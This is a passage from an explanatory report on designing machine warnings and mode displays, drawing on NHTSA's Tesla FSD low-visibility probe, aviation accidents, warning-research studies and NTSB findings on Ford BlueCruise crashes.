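Tesla estimated that this update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. That does not mean the update would have prevented those three, and it apparently would not have changed the other six. When it opened its engineering analysis, NHTSA (2026) raised concerns about the system both as Tesla first released it and as later updated. NHTSA did not yet know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it, and it planned to analyse six additional incidents that might be related.

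The nine crashes cannot show how often the warnings fail, because NHTSA selected only crashes and so left out every drive on which FSD detected fog and the driver took over in time. There may also have been more crashes. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying crashes uniformly, and NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting.

### What the regulator wants to know

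The letter of 2 July 2026 contains 24 requests, several of which divide the problem much as the braking calculation does. NHTSA asks how long the system takes to recognize that its view has become obscured, how long it then takes to alert the driver, and how long after an alert it disengages. It also asks what the car does in the meantime, such as braking, and which conditions the system cannot recognize at all. For fog, smoke and glare, it asks for the maximum distances at which the car can detect an object and classify it. Comparing those distances with the stopping distance would show how fast the car can safely drive.

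For each crash, NHTSA asks Tesla for the time between the last visibility alert and the impact. The request covers crashes in which FSD was on at any time in the preceding 15 seconds, so a crash counts even if the system switched itself off just before impact. Tesla must also sort the alerts into visual, visual with sound, and "non-driver facing", the last of which may help an engineer later but give the driver no chance to act.

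According to NHTSA, Tesla changed the colour of its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow in 2024 and removed the chime. In one request, NHTSA asks for Tesla's reasons and for any tests of how the change affected drivers' ability to recognize that they needed to intervene. A driver looking at the road is more likely to miss a silent message on a screen. But if the red alert often sounded when the cameras could see well enough, drivers may have been learning to ignore it, and a quieter alert could have been a reasonable response.

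The counts of true and false detections that NHTSA has requested would help settle this. NHTSA also asks what Tesla changed to reduce false detections of poor visibility and the needless braking they cause, and whether those changes made the system miss more real cases. If they did, Tesla may have made the cars more comfortable in clear weather but delayed their warnings in fog.

NHTSA also asks whether each of 15 public statements by Tesla or its chief executive, Elon Musk, implies that FSD is more capable than it is. One is a Tesla post that the system "can drive in whiteout conditions". NHTSA suggests in its letter that drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had impaired FSD, or that they were responsible for intervening. A driver who believes that a car can handle fog has less reason to treat a yellow message as urgent.

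### Tesla's position

Most of Tesla's answers are not public. Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024) asked NHTSA to keep the marked parts of Tesla's first response confidential permanently. It said those parts described how FSD works in reduced visibility and how Tesla investigates incidents, and that competitors could use them to improve their own cars and "nefarious actors" could use them to smear the brand. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) says that a later response has no public version because Tesla requested confidentiality for all of it. Outsiders therefore can't check the estimate of three crashes in nine.

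Musk has defended the decision to rely on cameras. In messages published in Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla's 'Radar Saves Us' document in FSD crash probe* (2026), an article critical of Tesla, he accepted that cameras with high-resolution radar would be better than cameras alone. But he said that no such radar existed, that ordinary radar added more noise than useful signal, and that safety would be higher without it. The article disputes his claim that no suitable radar existed. In a public post quoted in Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*, Musk argued that people drive with eyes and brains, so cameras and neural networks should be enough.

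Musk's argument about noise has some force for driving, since a radar that falsely reports obstacles can make a car brake unnecessarily. It is weaker for self-diagnosis. A car that has only cameras must infer from the impaired images that its cameras are blinded, because it has no sensor that works in fog to compare them with. NHTSA has asked for the records behind an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to what Tesla understood about these limits. The document's contents are not public, and its title doesn't establish what Tesla concluded.

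Tesla also says it has dealt with glare. On an earnings call in April 2025, it described a "direct photon-counting" capability that, in NHTSA's account, eliminates the degradation glare causes. NHTSA has asked for the test results and a list of the cars that have it. Even if the claim is right, it covers only glare, and the crashes also involved fog and dust.

Tesla argues that FSD makes driving safer. Teslarati's *Tesla plans big safety improvements for Full Self-Driving v15* (2026) reports Tesla's figures of 5.1 to 5.7 million miles between major collisions with FSD on, compared with about 699,000 for the average American car. The figure for Teslas driven by hand with safety features such as automatic braking is about 2.1 million, which reduces FSD's advantage from about seven times to between 2.4 and 2.7 times. These averages cover all conditions, and most miles are driven in clear weather,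 so a system could have a good overall record and still warn too late in fog.

### Developments since August 2026

Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026. On 6 August, NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of the 24 requests, including those for the crash details, the "Radar Saves Us" records, the list of driver alerts and the changes made to reduce false detections. The 12 August deadline still applied to the time intervals, the reasons for the quieter alert and the error counts for the detection software.

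The investigation was continuing in October, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026). The article followed a 13 October crash in California, where a Tesla hit a parked police car and seriously injured two officers. The driver reportedly told investigators that he had been asleep with FSD on. Investigators had not confirmed that FSD was on or that poor visibility played any part.

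In November Tesla began releasing version 15 of FSD to early-access drivers. In the release notes, reproduced in Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026), Tesla claims a 25-fold improvement in the rate of critical interventions and better speed handling in bad weather, and says driver monitoring is less strict in the faster driving profiles. A lower intervention rate would be a real gain, but it doesn't measure how early a car warns its driver when the cameras are blinded.

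An engineering analysis can lead to a recall or end with no defect found, as Land Line's *Tesla 'self-driving' feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* explains.

### Two failures in aviation

Aircraft designers met the same problems earlier, and accident investigators have described them in far more detail than the Tesla file allows.

On 1 June 2009, Air France flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic on its way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, killing all 228 people on board. France's air accident investigation agency, the BEA, concluded in its final report (2012) that ice crystals had blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The speed readings became inconsistent and the autopilot disconnected. The pilot at the controls then raised the nose until the aircraft stalled, meaning the wings met the air at too steep an angle to produce enough lift.

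A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds and then stopped, although the aircraft was still stalled and falling at about 10,000 feet a minute. The warning used sensors that measure the angle of the oncoming air, and the software treated their readings as invalid when the measured airspeed was below 60 knots. As the stall deepened, the measured speed fell below that limit and the warning switched off. About half a minute later, the pilot correctly pushed the nose down. The speed readings became valid again and the warning came back, so from the cockpit it seemed that pushing the nose down had set it off.

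The silence can't explain the whole accident, since the crew had already failed to recover during nearly a minute of continuous warning. The BEA also pointed to gaps in training and to brief stall warnings at the start that the crew could have taken for false alarms. It noted that the computers had identified the inconsistent airspeeds, but no cockpit display showed this clearly. The BEA recommended reviewing how the stall warning works when measured speeds are very low.

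The Boeing 737 MAX was meant to report a faulty sensor by displaying the words "AOA DISAGREE" when the readings from its two angle-of-attack sensors differed by more than 10 degrees for more than 10 seconds. Boeing intended this alert to be standard, but in the delivered software it worked only on aircraft whose airline had bought an optional display. A US House of Representatives committee reported in 2020 that the alert didn't work on about 80% of the fleet. Boeing discovered the problem in August 2017 and planned to correct it in 2020, but did not tell the regulator or its customers until after a Lion Air 737 MAX had crashed in October 2018, killing 189 people.

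One of that aircraft's sensors was wrong by about 21 degrees, and an automatic system that relied on it repeatedly pushed the nose down. Indonesia's accident investigators (2019) listed the missing alert as a contributing factor. The aircraft had shown related problems on its previous flight, which landed safely. Because the alert never appeared, that crew could not record it, and the maintenance engineers could not use it to help find the bad sensor. The Indonesian finding suggests that the alert might have been most useful to those engineers, the night before the final flight. Boeing maintained that the alert was not necessary for safe flight, and two words on a display would not have told the pilots what the automatic system was doing.

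### Design rules

The warning system needs its own check, and the operator should find out when it isn't working. Testing each part separately is not enough, because on the 737 MAX the sensors, the display and the comparison could all have passed while the alert remained inactive. An end-to-end test would feed in two readings that differ by 15 degrees, wait 10 seconds and confirm that the alert appears, on every version of the product that customers can buy. Cars do a small part of this by lighting the warning lamps at start-up. If the check fails during operation, the message should describe the lost protection, for instance "Visibility monitoring unavailable".

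Silence should never mean both "no problem" and "no information". In the earlier example of a machine with a 95% hit rate, silence cut the chance of a hazard from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 20,000. If the detector has failed, the chance is still 1 in 1,000, but the display looks the same. The usual remedy is a heartbeat, a signal that the detector sends at short intervals to a separate component, which raises the alarm if the signal stops. The operator's screen can then stay quiet in normal use. A heartbeat shows only that the detector is running, so a camera that is sending washed-out pictures on schedule also needs one of the checks on image quality.

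The same rule applies to invalid data. When the software can no longer determine whether an aircraft is stalled, it shouldn't respond as it would if the stall had ended. It could hold the last warning for a set time, or replace it with a message that stall detection has been lost. Both options have drawbacks. A held warning, for example, may outlast the danger. But in either case the pilots would know that the problem might still be there.

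The machine should also announce when a capability returns. Otherwise a supervisor may keep a repaired robot idle, or assume that a function is back because the fault message has disappeared. The designer has to keep these announcements from becoming a nuisance. Suppose a delivery robot passes through six patches of fog in two minutes, with less than 30 seconds between patches. If it reports every loss and recovery, the supervisor gets 12 messages. If it reports a recovery only after 30 seconds of clear images, the supervisor gets two. The robot should drive slowly throughout. In a car, the automation should not take back control just because a function has returned, since a driver who has just taken over may not notice that the car has started steering again.

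## Wording and presenting a warning

A machine can detect a fault early and still get no help because the operator doesn't understand the message, as when the pallet truck's supervisor misread "BRK DEG 2". Designers choose a warning's words, sounds and colours long before anyone needs it, so they have time to get them right.

### Noticing, understanding, believing and acting

Warning researchers often use the communication-human information processing (C-HIP) model to describe the human steps between detection and action. *Research-based guidelines for warning design and evaluation* (Wogalter, Conzola and Smith-Jackson, 2002) describes the model, in which a source sends a message through a channel to a receiver, who has to notice it, understand it, believe it, feel motivated to act, and then act. In a review of workplace warnings, Conzola and Wogalter (2001) split noticing into two steps.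 People must switch their attention to the warning and then keep it there long enough to take in the information, and a beep can attract attention without holding it.

The stages help designers decide what to repair. Suppose that 100 operators receive a warning, of whom 95 notice it, 60 understand it, 55 believe it and 50 act. If the later losses stayed in proportion, a louder sound that everyone noticed would raise the number who act to only about 53, while wording that everyone who noticed the warning could understand would raise it to about 79. If operators notice and understand the warning but don't believe it because the last ten were false, neither change will help much, and the louder sound may annoy them.

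### The parts of a warning

Wogalter and colleagues list four parts of a warning: a signal word such as DANGER, the hazard, the consequence of ignoring it, and an instruction for avoiding it. In the studies they review, people consistently rank DANGER as the most serious signal word and NOTICE as the least. People distinguish WARNING from CAUTION less clearly, so a designer shouldn't rely on those two words alone to indicate different levels of urgency. On a machine, colour and sound can convey most of what the signal word would, so the text needs to state only the hazard, the consequence and the instruction.

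1. Name the condition in terms the operator can recognize, such as "Front camera blocked".
2. State what it means for the task: "Robot can't detect people ahead."
3. Give the action as a command: "Keep people out of aisle 4."
4. Delete any part that the others make obvious. "Fire" needs no consequence.
5. If the operator has only seconds, put the action first.
6. Move the cause and the fault code to a second layer, such as a details page or the maintenance log.

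A warning should state a specific consequence. Wogalter and colleagues contrast "Severe lung injury can result" with the vaguer "You could be injured". People who read more explicit warnings rated the danger higher, understood the hazard better and were more inclined to be careful. However, Wogalter and colleagues caution that few people will read a very long description of a hazard. Much of this research concerns labels and signs, whose readers can take their time.

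The order matters most in speech, because a listener can't skip ahead. A car might say, "The front camera is blocked by mud, so the car cannot detect vehicles ahead. Brake now." At an assumed 2.5 words per second, the driver hears "Brake" after 5.6 seconds. At 108 km/h, the car travels 168 metres in that time. If "Brake now" comes first, the driver hears it within a second.

When time is shortest, some aircraft warnings state only a command and others only a condition. *Flightcrew Alerting* (2010), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration, gives "PULL UP" and "WINDSHEAR" as examples. "WINDSHEAR" contains no instruction, but pilots have been trained to respond to it. An untrained driver who sees an unfamiliar one-word warning has no such routine to follow.

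A command, unlike a description, can also make things worse if the machine has misjudged the situation and the operator obeys at once. "Brake" is nearly always reasonable in front of an obstacle, whereas "Steer left" could send a car into a cyclist its sensors missed. Designers should probably reserve commands for cases where one action is almost always right, and otherwise have the machine name the condition and let the operator choose.

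### Plain language for the people who will read it

Two standards are useful for wording warnings. ISO 24495-1, the international plain-language standard published in 2023, defines language as plain if the intended readers can find what they need, understand it and use it. Simplified Technical English, which the aerospace industry developed for maintenance manuals, is much stricter. It has a dictionary of roughly 900 approved words, generally with one meaning each. For instance, "follow" means only "come after", so writers use "obey" when they refer to instructions. An instruction sentence may have at most 20 words and normally contains only one instruction. Safety instructions begin with a command or a condition, and then explain the risk.

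The writing habits behind both standards also apply to warnings, although the standards are mainly for documents and a 20-word sentence is far too long for an urgent alert. The examples below are invented.

| Rule | Poor | Better |
|---|---|---|
| Use familiar words | "Locomotion inhibited" | "Robot stopped" |
| Use active verbs | "Manual control must be assumed" | "Steer now" |
| Give one instruction per message | "Check load, reset scanner and confirm route" | "Check the load" |
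| Explain or avoid abbreviations | "LDR OCC F" | "Front sensor blocked" |
| Keep names consistent | "Autopark", "parking assist" and "APS" for one function | "Automatic parking" everywhere |

If a job has three steps, the machine can show the second when the operator finishes the first. The labels on the controls should also match the wording of the messages. If a message says "Press STOP" but the button is labelled "Halt", the operator will take longer to find it.

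A short code can be clearer to a trained operator than a full sentence. The FAA recommends that text alerts for pilots have three elements: a general heading (HYD, for hydraulics), a location (L or R) and a condition (FAIL). A passenger wouldn't understand "HYD L FAIL", but the format is meant to let a pilot match the alert to the title of a checklist. "There is a problem with the hydraulics" is easier English but much less useful, because it doesn't identify the system, and the procedure for losing one hydraulic system differs from the procedure for losing two. When two systems fail, the FAA suggests replacing the separate alerts with a single "collector message", so that the crew doesn't start the wrong checklist.

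Fault codes let experts search a log, compare a fault with one from last month, or describe it over the phone to someone who speaks another language. The designer can keep the codes and still write plainly by showing each reader a different message. A fleet supervisor might see "Robot 12 can't lift. Send a technician", while the technician sees "LIFT-M2 overcurrent, 41 A". The code should be the same on the screen, in the log and in the manual.

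### Text, symbol, speech, tone, light or vibration

No single channel is both fast and precise in all conditions.

| Channel | Speed | Precision | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Slow, because the operator must look and read | High: can give the part, place and deadline | Operator is looking elsewhere, or can't read the language |
| Symbol | Fast once the operator looks | Good for concrete things, poor for abstract ones | Small, worn, cluttered or unfamiliar |
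| Speech | Gets attention quickly but takes seconds to finish | High | Noise, conversation, overlapping messages |
| Tone | Very fast | Low, unless the operator has learned its meaning | Noise, hearing loss, too many similar tones |
| Light | Fast if it is in view | Low, though its position can show a direction | Bright sun, or operator facing away |
| Vibration | Very fast | Low, though it can suggest a direction | No contact with the seat, wheel or handset; rough ground; thick gloves |

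In a simulator study with 101 participants, Petermeijer, Doubek and de Winter found that drivers responded faster to takeover requests by sound or vibration than to visual ones. Matsuo, Liu and colleagues cite that result as their reason for using speech in *An Educational Human Machine Interface Providing Request-to-Intervene Trigger and Reason Explanation* (2026). They also describe an experiment in which a steering wheel's grip moved under the driver's palms to suggest a direction, which reassured drivers about a decision more than it helped them make one. In another experiment, a strip of lights showed drivers that there was a roadblock as well as requesting a takeover. The extra cue prompted them to check their surroundings and shortened their reaction times.

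Symbols are often not universally understood. According to Wogalter and colleagues, an international standard accepts a safety symbol if 67% of people understand it, while an American one requires 85%. A third of readers won't understand a symbol that only just meets the international standard, so it usually needs text beside it. Placement also affects whether people notice a warning. In one study they cite, 98% of participants noticed a warning fixed to the filing cabinet they were using. For a robot's supervisor, the equivalent place is the part of the screen that shows the robot, rather than a separate message tab.

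Alerting operators through two senses compensates for some of these weaknesses. A US regulation, quoted by FAA (2022), requires the more urgent cockpit alerts to attract attention through at least two senses. If operators miss a screen message 20% of the time and a tone 10% of the time, they miss both only 2% of the time, provided the two failures are independent, which they often aren't. A warehouse worker wearing ear defenders and facing away from the robot will miss both its lamp and its siren, and would need something like a vibrating wristband. Tesla reduced its visibility alert to one sense when it removed the chime.

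Where practical, the FAA wants spoken alerts to match the displayed text word for word and to start at the same time. Otherwise the operator has to work out whether the two alerts refer to the same problem.

### Showing urgency with colour and sound

The aviation scheme sorts alerts by how soon the crew must know about them and how soon they must act. It uses "warning" only for the top level, a narrower sense than in the rest of this report. The robot examples are invented.

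| Level | Crew must know | Crew must act | Colour | Comparable robot message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | At once | At once | Red | "Stop robot 4. Person in its path." |
| Caution | At once | Soon afterwards | Amber or yellow | "Robot 4 battery at 8%. Send it to charge." |
| Advisory | In time | Possibly later | Any distinct colour except red or green | "Robot 4 brush worn." |

Green is unsuitable for advisories because pilots associate it with normal conditions. Advisories don't need a sound, since nobody has to know about them immediately. The FAA also tells designers to limit red and amber elsewhere in the cockpit so that crews don't become desensitized to them. Similarly, a warehouse dashboard that uses red for its company logo and late orders weakens red as a signal for emergency stops.

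Colour alone isn't enough to convey the message, because some operators are colour-blind and some displays have only one colour. For single-colour displays, the FAA suggests distinguishing alert levels by shape, size and position, which would also help colour-blind operators.

The sound of a warning can affect how urgent it seems. Wogalter and colleagues cite a study of parking aids in which people judged a tone more urgent when it pulsed more than six times a second. In another study, more urgent signals produced faster responses. Familiar sounds can work better than abstract tones. In simulated driving, a tyre skid and a long horn blast led to better driving than abstract tones did.

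People can tell apart and remember only a limited number of sounds. The FAA says studies differ but generally support using fewer than ten distinct tones. It recommends that each tone differ from the others in more than one way, such as pitch and rhythm, and build up over 20 to 30 milliseconds to avoid startling the crew. It advises against a voice that sounds panicked, because crews from different cultures may interpret it differently. Once operators have noticed an alert, they should usually be able to silence it without losing the message.

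The same object may call for different levels of urgency in different places. The patrol robot in *See Something, Say Something* (Oza, Shah and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to judge the context. It responds to a knife in a kitchen with a calm remark, but to one in a corridor with an alarm and an urgent message. This should reduce needless alarms, but the system took about 12 seconds on average from camera image to message, long enough for a person walking at 1.4 metres a second to cover about 17 metres. The robot falls back on a prewritten alert after 20 seconds. For urgent hazards, it would make more sense to play the prewritten alert first and add the details when they are ready.

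### Does giving a reason help?

"Take over" is quicker to say than "Accident ahead, take over", but the longer message directs the driver's attention to the problem. In *Effect of Transparency and Message Framing on Drivers' Subjective Perceptions and Behaviors*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of giving a reason in a driving simulator. Each of 31 young drivers made four drives and had 7 seconds to respond to an accident on the road. Two messages mentioned the accident and two didn't. In each pair, one message described a gain ("slowing down = fewer collisions") and the other a loss ("not slowing down = more collisions").

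Drivers took control 0.88 seconds sooner when the message mentioned the accident (p = 0.02), which is about 13 metres at the speed in the experiment. Framing the message as a gain or a loss made no reliable difference to takeover time. Drivers found loss messages more irritating, by about half a point on a five-point scale, and less convincing. There seems to be little reason to phrase an urgent message as a threat.

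The 0.88-second figure is much less certain than it looks. When the message gave no reason, the experimenter also pressed the brake to imitate a car slowing by itself. Drivers who felt the car braking may have seen less need to act, so the missing reason might not explain their delay. The analysis also appears to treat all 124 drives as independent, although each person contributed four. None of the messages told the driver to take over.

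In *The role of take-over cue informativity in interrupted take-over requests*, Berger, Damm and colleagues (2026) tested whether it helps to tell people what kind of action is coming. They analysed data from 45 people, with an average age of 23, who watched videos of a moving car. A visual cue indicated a lane change, a speed change, or only that one of the two was coming. A sign then showed the exact change, and participants responded by pressing a button. In half of the trials, they first had to decide whether a string of letters was a real word, which stood in for a distraction such as a phone call during a takeover.

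People responded in 585 milliseconds on average after a specific cue and 628 after a generic one, and errors were rare with both. An interruption reduced the specific cue's advantage from 50 milliseconds to 37. The researchers had suspected that an interruption might reverse the advantage, because people who have prepared for one task must suppress it to do another. People were 31 milliseconds slower at the interrupting word task after a specific cue than after a generic one. Berger and colleagues recommend specific cues and suggest that cars block incoming calls during a takeover.

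The experiment found a real but tiny benefit of 43 milliseconds, in which a car at 108 km/h travels 1.3 metres. Participants expected a request on every trial, so the result is weak evidence about a driver who is reading when the first request in months arrives. Such a driver might gain much more from a specific cue, or might not take it in at all.

### Messages that teach a machine's limits

Giving the reason for a warning can also help the operator next time, by showing them the machine's limits. Matsuo and colleagues tested this with 45 drivers aged 22 to 28, in three groups of 15, using a simulated car with conditional automation. The car could not handle curves with a radius under 230 metres or fog that cut visibility below 40 metres. All the drivers read about these limits beforehand. The car requested a takeover 10 seconds before it reached such a curve or fog.

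One group heard only "Take over!", repeated once. The second also heard what had triggered the request, as in "Thick fog, take over!". The third heard the same request as the second and, after switching the automation back on, a 10-second explanation that included the limit. At 80 km/h a car travels 222 metres in 10 seconds, so an explanation during the request would have used up the whole time budget.

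After 13 drives, the researchers removed the request. The car approached a sharp curve in clear weather, gave no message, and switched off its automation at the limit. Drivers who did nothing hit the guardrail about 1.5 seconds later.

| Message | Median score on a 13-question test of the limits | Took over before the automation switched off | Collided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request only | 9 | 4 of 15 | 7 of 15 |
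| Request and trigger | 12 | 5 of 15 | 6 of 15 |
| Request, trigger and later explanation | 13 | 12 of 15 | 1 of 15 |

Naming the trigger improved test scores but hardly changed what drivers did when the warning failed. The explanation seems to have changed their behaviour, and it didn't increase the workload they reported. However, the third group heard the exact limits up to eight more times than the others, shortly before a test on those limits, so repetition may have mattered more than the explanation. Nobody checked whether the drivers still remembered the limits a month later. The groups were small, and the drivers had nothing to do but watch the road. Matsuo and colleagues didn't report how fast each group answered ordinary requests, so the experiment can't confirm the time saving that Zhang and colleagues found.

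### When more information doesn't help

Extra words can make a message worse even when they are accurate and relevant. In an experiment by Wright and colleagues, which Matsuo and colleagues summarize, drivers heard "take over control", "crosswalk ahead" or "crosswalk ahead, scan for pedestrians". Drivers were most likely to avoid a crash when they heard "crosswalk ahead". The added instruction in the longest message may have delayed drivers or narrowed what they looked for.

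The way a warning is presented can also slow people's responses. In *The Design of Informative Take-Over Requests for Semi-Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems* (2024), people supervising a simulated drone heard the reason for a takeover request while the display highlighted the relevant sensor information. Timing the highlights to match the spoken words lengthened response times without improving accuracy. People may have taken longer because they waited for the voice to reach each item instead of reading ahead.

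Dixon, Schneider and colleagues studied how drivers judged automation that blocked their control of the car or took it away. The drivers' judgements depended largely on the driving situation, and text messages had only a minor influence.

These results support stating the cause briefly in the urgent message and giving a longer explanation afterwards. They don't show how long the urgent message can be, which presumably depends on the time available and how well the operator knows the machine.

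### Three messages rewritten

The messages, times and distances below are invented.

A partially automated car driving at 108 km/h enters thick fog and silently displays "ADAS performance may be degraded due to environmental conditions (C-1147)". A better warning starts with a sound, followed by the spoken words "Slow down. Fog is blocking the cameras". The display shows the same text, with a second line that reads "Car may not brake for vehicles ahead".

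The action comes first because the car covers 30 metres every second. The warning includes a sound because the driver should be looking at the road. "Fog" replaces "environmental conditions" so that the driver can check the claim through the windscreen. The new second line names the failure that matters most, which "may be degraded" didn't identify. "ADAS" (advanced driver assistance systems) is an engineer's abbreviation that many drivers won't know. The code goes to the service log, and the car can explain its visibility limit after the drive.

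In the warehouse example, the pallet truck's original message is "BRK DEG 2". The new version is "STOP truck 7. Weak brakes, ramp ahead", beside a button labelled "STOP truck 7". It names the truck because the supervisor watches several. It describes the fault in words because "DEG" could mean "degraded" or "degrees", and nothing explains the 2. It mentions the ramp because the ramp makes this fault urgent, while weak brakes on a flat floor might wait until the delivery is finished. The mechanic still gets "BRK DEG 2".

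In the original example, the supervisor needed 22 seconds but had only 20. If the new wording cuts the time to understand the message from 5 seconds to 2, the total falls to 19 and the truck stops in time. The supervisor still takes 8 seconds to notice the message, so adding a distinctive tone might save even more.

The third machine is a camera drone that has lost its satellite position and is drifting at 5 metres a second towards a power line 60 metres away. Its controller announces: "Warning. GNSS signal integrity insufficient. RTH function has been disabled. Please verify compass calibration, check surroundings and assume manual control." The drone will reach the power line in 12 seconds. At 2.5 words a second, the pilot waits nearly 7 seconds to hear the one urgent instruction, "assume manual control".

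The replacement is "Fly manually. GPS lost", with "Automatic return is off" on the screen. The compass check can wait until the drone has landed. "GPS" stays, although it is an abbreviation and "GNSS" is more accurate, because pilots are more likely to know it. The line about automatic return should stay because a worried pilot's first impulse may be to press the return button. The controller should also vibrate, since the pilot is probably watching the drone rather than the screen. A beginner who has always relied on automatic positioning may not know what "Fly manually" involves, and only a comprehension test with such pilots would show whether they do.

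## Showing which mode is active and keeping the driver attentive

Most of the time nothing is wrong with a machine, and its operator mainly needs to know which mode is active. An operator who mistakes the mode may wait for the machine to do something that is now the operator's job.

### Mode confusion in the cockpit

In the 1990s the psychologists Nadine Sarter and David Woods surveyed airline pilots and tested them in simulators to study how they used flight management computers. Experienced pilots could use the computers in routine flight, but in unusual situations they often lost track of what the automation was doing. Their 1995 paper, *How in the World Did We Ever Get into That Mode?*, explains how automation changes the typical mistake. On a simple device, the mode changes only when someone changes it, and the usual error is an action that would have been right in another mode. An autopilot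 can also change mode by itself, for example when the aircraft reaches a selected altitude, and a pilot who doesn't notice may fail to act.

Modes that share a control and a display are especially easy to confuse. In January 1992 an Air Inter Airbus A320 flew into a mountain near Strasbourg, killing 87 people. French investigators could not establish the cause for certain. One likely explanation was that the pilots meant to set a descent angle of 3.3 degrees, but the autopilot was in a mode that treated the entry as 3,300 feet a minute, about four times as fast as they intended. The display showed "-3.3" for the angle and "-33" for the descent rate. Airbus later changed the descent rate to show all four digits.

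### The same problem in cars

A driver may have to keep track of whether the car is using cruise control alone, cruise control with steering, or hands-free driving, which feel alike on a straight road but give the driver different duties. Suppose a car can no longer detect the lane markings and stops steering, but still controls its speed. If it drifts sideways at 0.3 metres a second and has 0.9 metres to spare, it will leave its lane in 3 seconds. A driver who saw the steering symbol disappear can easily correct the drift, but one who missed it may spend the first 2 seconds waiting for the car to correct itself.

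Ford found this kind of confusion before it launched BlueCruise, its hands-free partial automation system. In an early trial that used General Motors' Super Cruise for comparison, 80% of participants missed critical cues when the system disengaged, according to Jacobs, in *Ford's hands-free BlueCruise under federal safety review following fatal crashes*. A quarter assumed the car could steer itself without lane markings. In Ford's own studies in 2019, more than half of participants pressed the wrong buttons or wrongly believed the system would correct lane drift. Ford redesigned the displays and reworded the alerts, and says this resolved the confusion before public release.

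BlueCruise has two modes, each with its own icon on the instrument panel. The most detailed public description comes from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the American accident investigation agency, which examined two fatal crashes in *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode and Stationary* (2026).

| | Hands-required | Hands-free |
|---|---|---|
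| Where it works | Most roads with suitable lane markings | Motorways that Ford has approved |
| Maximum cruising speed | 113 mph (182 km/h) | 80 mph (129 km/h) |
| Driver's hands | On the wheel | May be off the wheel |
| Driver's eyes | On the road | On the road |
| How the car checks | Steering force and gaze | Gaze |

The modes can change quickly, and not always at the driver's request. If the driver accelerates past 80 mph in hands-free mode, the car switches to hands-required mode. Shortly before one of the crashes, the system went from standby to off, back to standby, then to hands-required and hands-free within 27 seconds.

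Some changes in what a car can do aren't classed as mode changes. Below 65 mph (105 km/h), adaptive cruise control in these Fords can brake for a stationary vehicle it detects. Above that speed it is designed not to, because Ford was concerned about false alarms from signs and bridges. The NTSB found that the owner's manual didn't specifically mention this limit. A separate automatic emergency braking system can still respond, but only when it detects a hazard with high confidence. If the display doesn't change at 65 mph, the car has in effect changed mode without alerting the driver.

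### Fewer modes, clear duties and announced changes

Removing a mode is the surest way to prevent drivers from confusing it with another. While BlueCruise is running, drivers can separately turn on or off automatic emergency braking and a version of cruise control that adjusts to speed limits, so BlueCruise's two modes have eight variants in total. If emergency braking always stayed on, as the NTSB recommends, there would be four. The evidence for having fewer modes comes more from accidents and pilots' errors than from experiments that compare different numbers of modes, and removing a mode may also remove something useful.

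Displays should state the person's duty as well as what the machine is doing. "Hold the wheel. Watch the road" is clearer than "Lane centring active", which leaves the driver to work out whether to hold the wheel. In the study by Czupi and Shi, people who saw descriptive names and short reminders understood their role better. But a display can't correct a driver's mistaken belief if the driver doesn't look at it, so a new icon isn't enough to signal an important change.

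Drivers most need to be told about mode changes that give them more to do. A driver who misses a switch from hands-free to hands-required may leave nobody steering when the automation reaches its limit, while one who misses a switch to hands-free harmlessly keeps holding the wheel. A designer could announce the switch to hands-free with a quiet message, and the switch to hands-required with a sound and text that stays until the driver holds the wheel.

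A little evidence from the road suggests that drivers respond to such messages. On one of the crash trips, BlueCruise switched twice from hands-free to hands-required, showing a visual alert each time, and the driver applied force to the wheel within 2 seconds both times. But this was one driver who knew the system, and the participants in Ford's early trial did much worse with Super Cruise.

### Two crashes in hands-free mode

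In both crashes, a 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-E in hands-free mode hit a stationary vehicle at night. Neither the drivers nor the cars braked or steered to avoid the collision.

On 24 February 2024, a 44-year-old man was driving a Ford through San Antonio, Texas, at about 75 mph (120 km/h) when it hit a Honda CR-V standing in the centre lane. The Honda's driver died. The Honda's driver had a very high blood alcohol level, but investigators couldn't determine why the Honda had stopped. The Ford's driver had been following directions on the car's central screen to a charging station. He told police that he saw "a black thing, and that's about all". The driver of a car ahead had avoided the Honda by changing lanes.

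On 3 March 2024, a 23-year-old woman was driving through roadworks in Philadelphia at about 72 mph (117 km/h) in a 45 mph (72 km/h) zone. Her car hit a Hyundai Elantra stopped behind a broken-down Toyota Prius, and the drivers of the two stopped cars died. The NTSB estimated her blood alcohol level at 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre, roughly twice the state's 0.08 standard for presuming impairment, and concluded that she was probably using a phone.

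The San Antonio driver told police that BlueCruise was on, and the Philadelphia driver said her car was in "auto drive" mode. So apparently neither driver was mistaken about whether the automation was on. The NTSB also ruled out unfamiliarity with the system as a factor. It attributed the drivers' failure to respond partly to overreliance, along with distraction in both crashes and alcohol in Philadelphia.

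### The alerts before impact

A camera on the steering column tracks the driver's eyes and head while BlueCruise is on. If the driver looks away from the road for 5 seconds straight, the car gives an alert. If the driver is looking at the instrument panel, the first alert is a message there, followed by a message and a chime 3 seconds later. If the driver is looking anywhere else off the road, the first alert includes the chime. Later alerts add a continuous sound and vibration. If the driver still doesn't look up, the car slows to 10 km/h or stops.

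In San Antonio, the car gave two audible alerts, 29 and 8 seconds before the crash. A driver at that speed needs about 193 metres to stop, assuming the same 3-second response and braking rate as in earlier examples. At the second alert, the Honda was about 267 metres away and in a clear line of sight, so the alert came early enough to help. But it was only a general prompt to look at the road, and the driver apparently looked up long enough to clear it and then returned to the screen.

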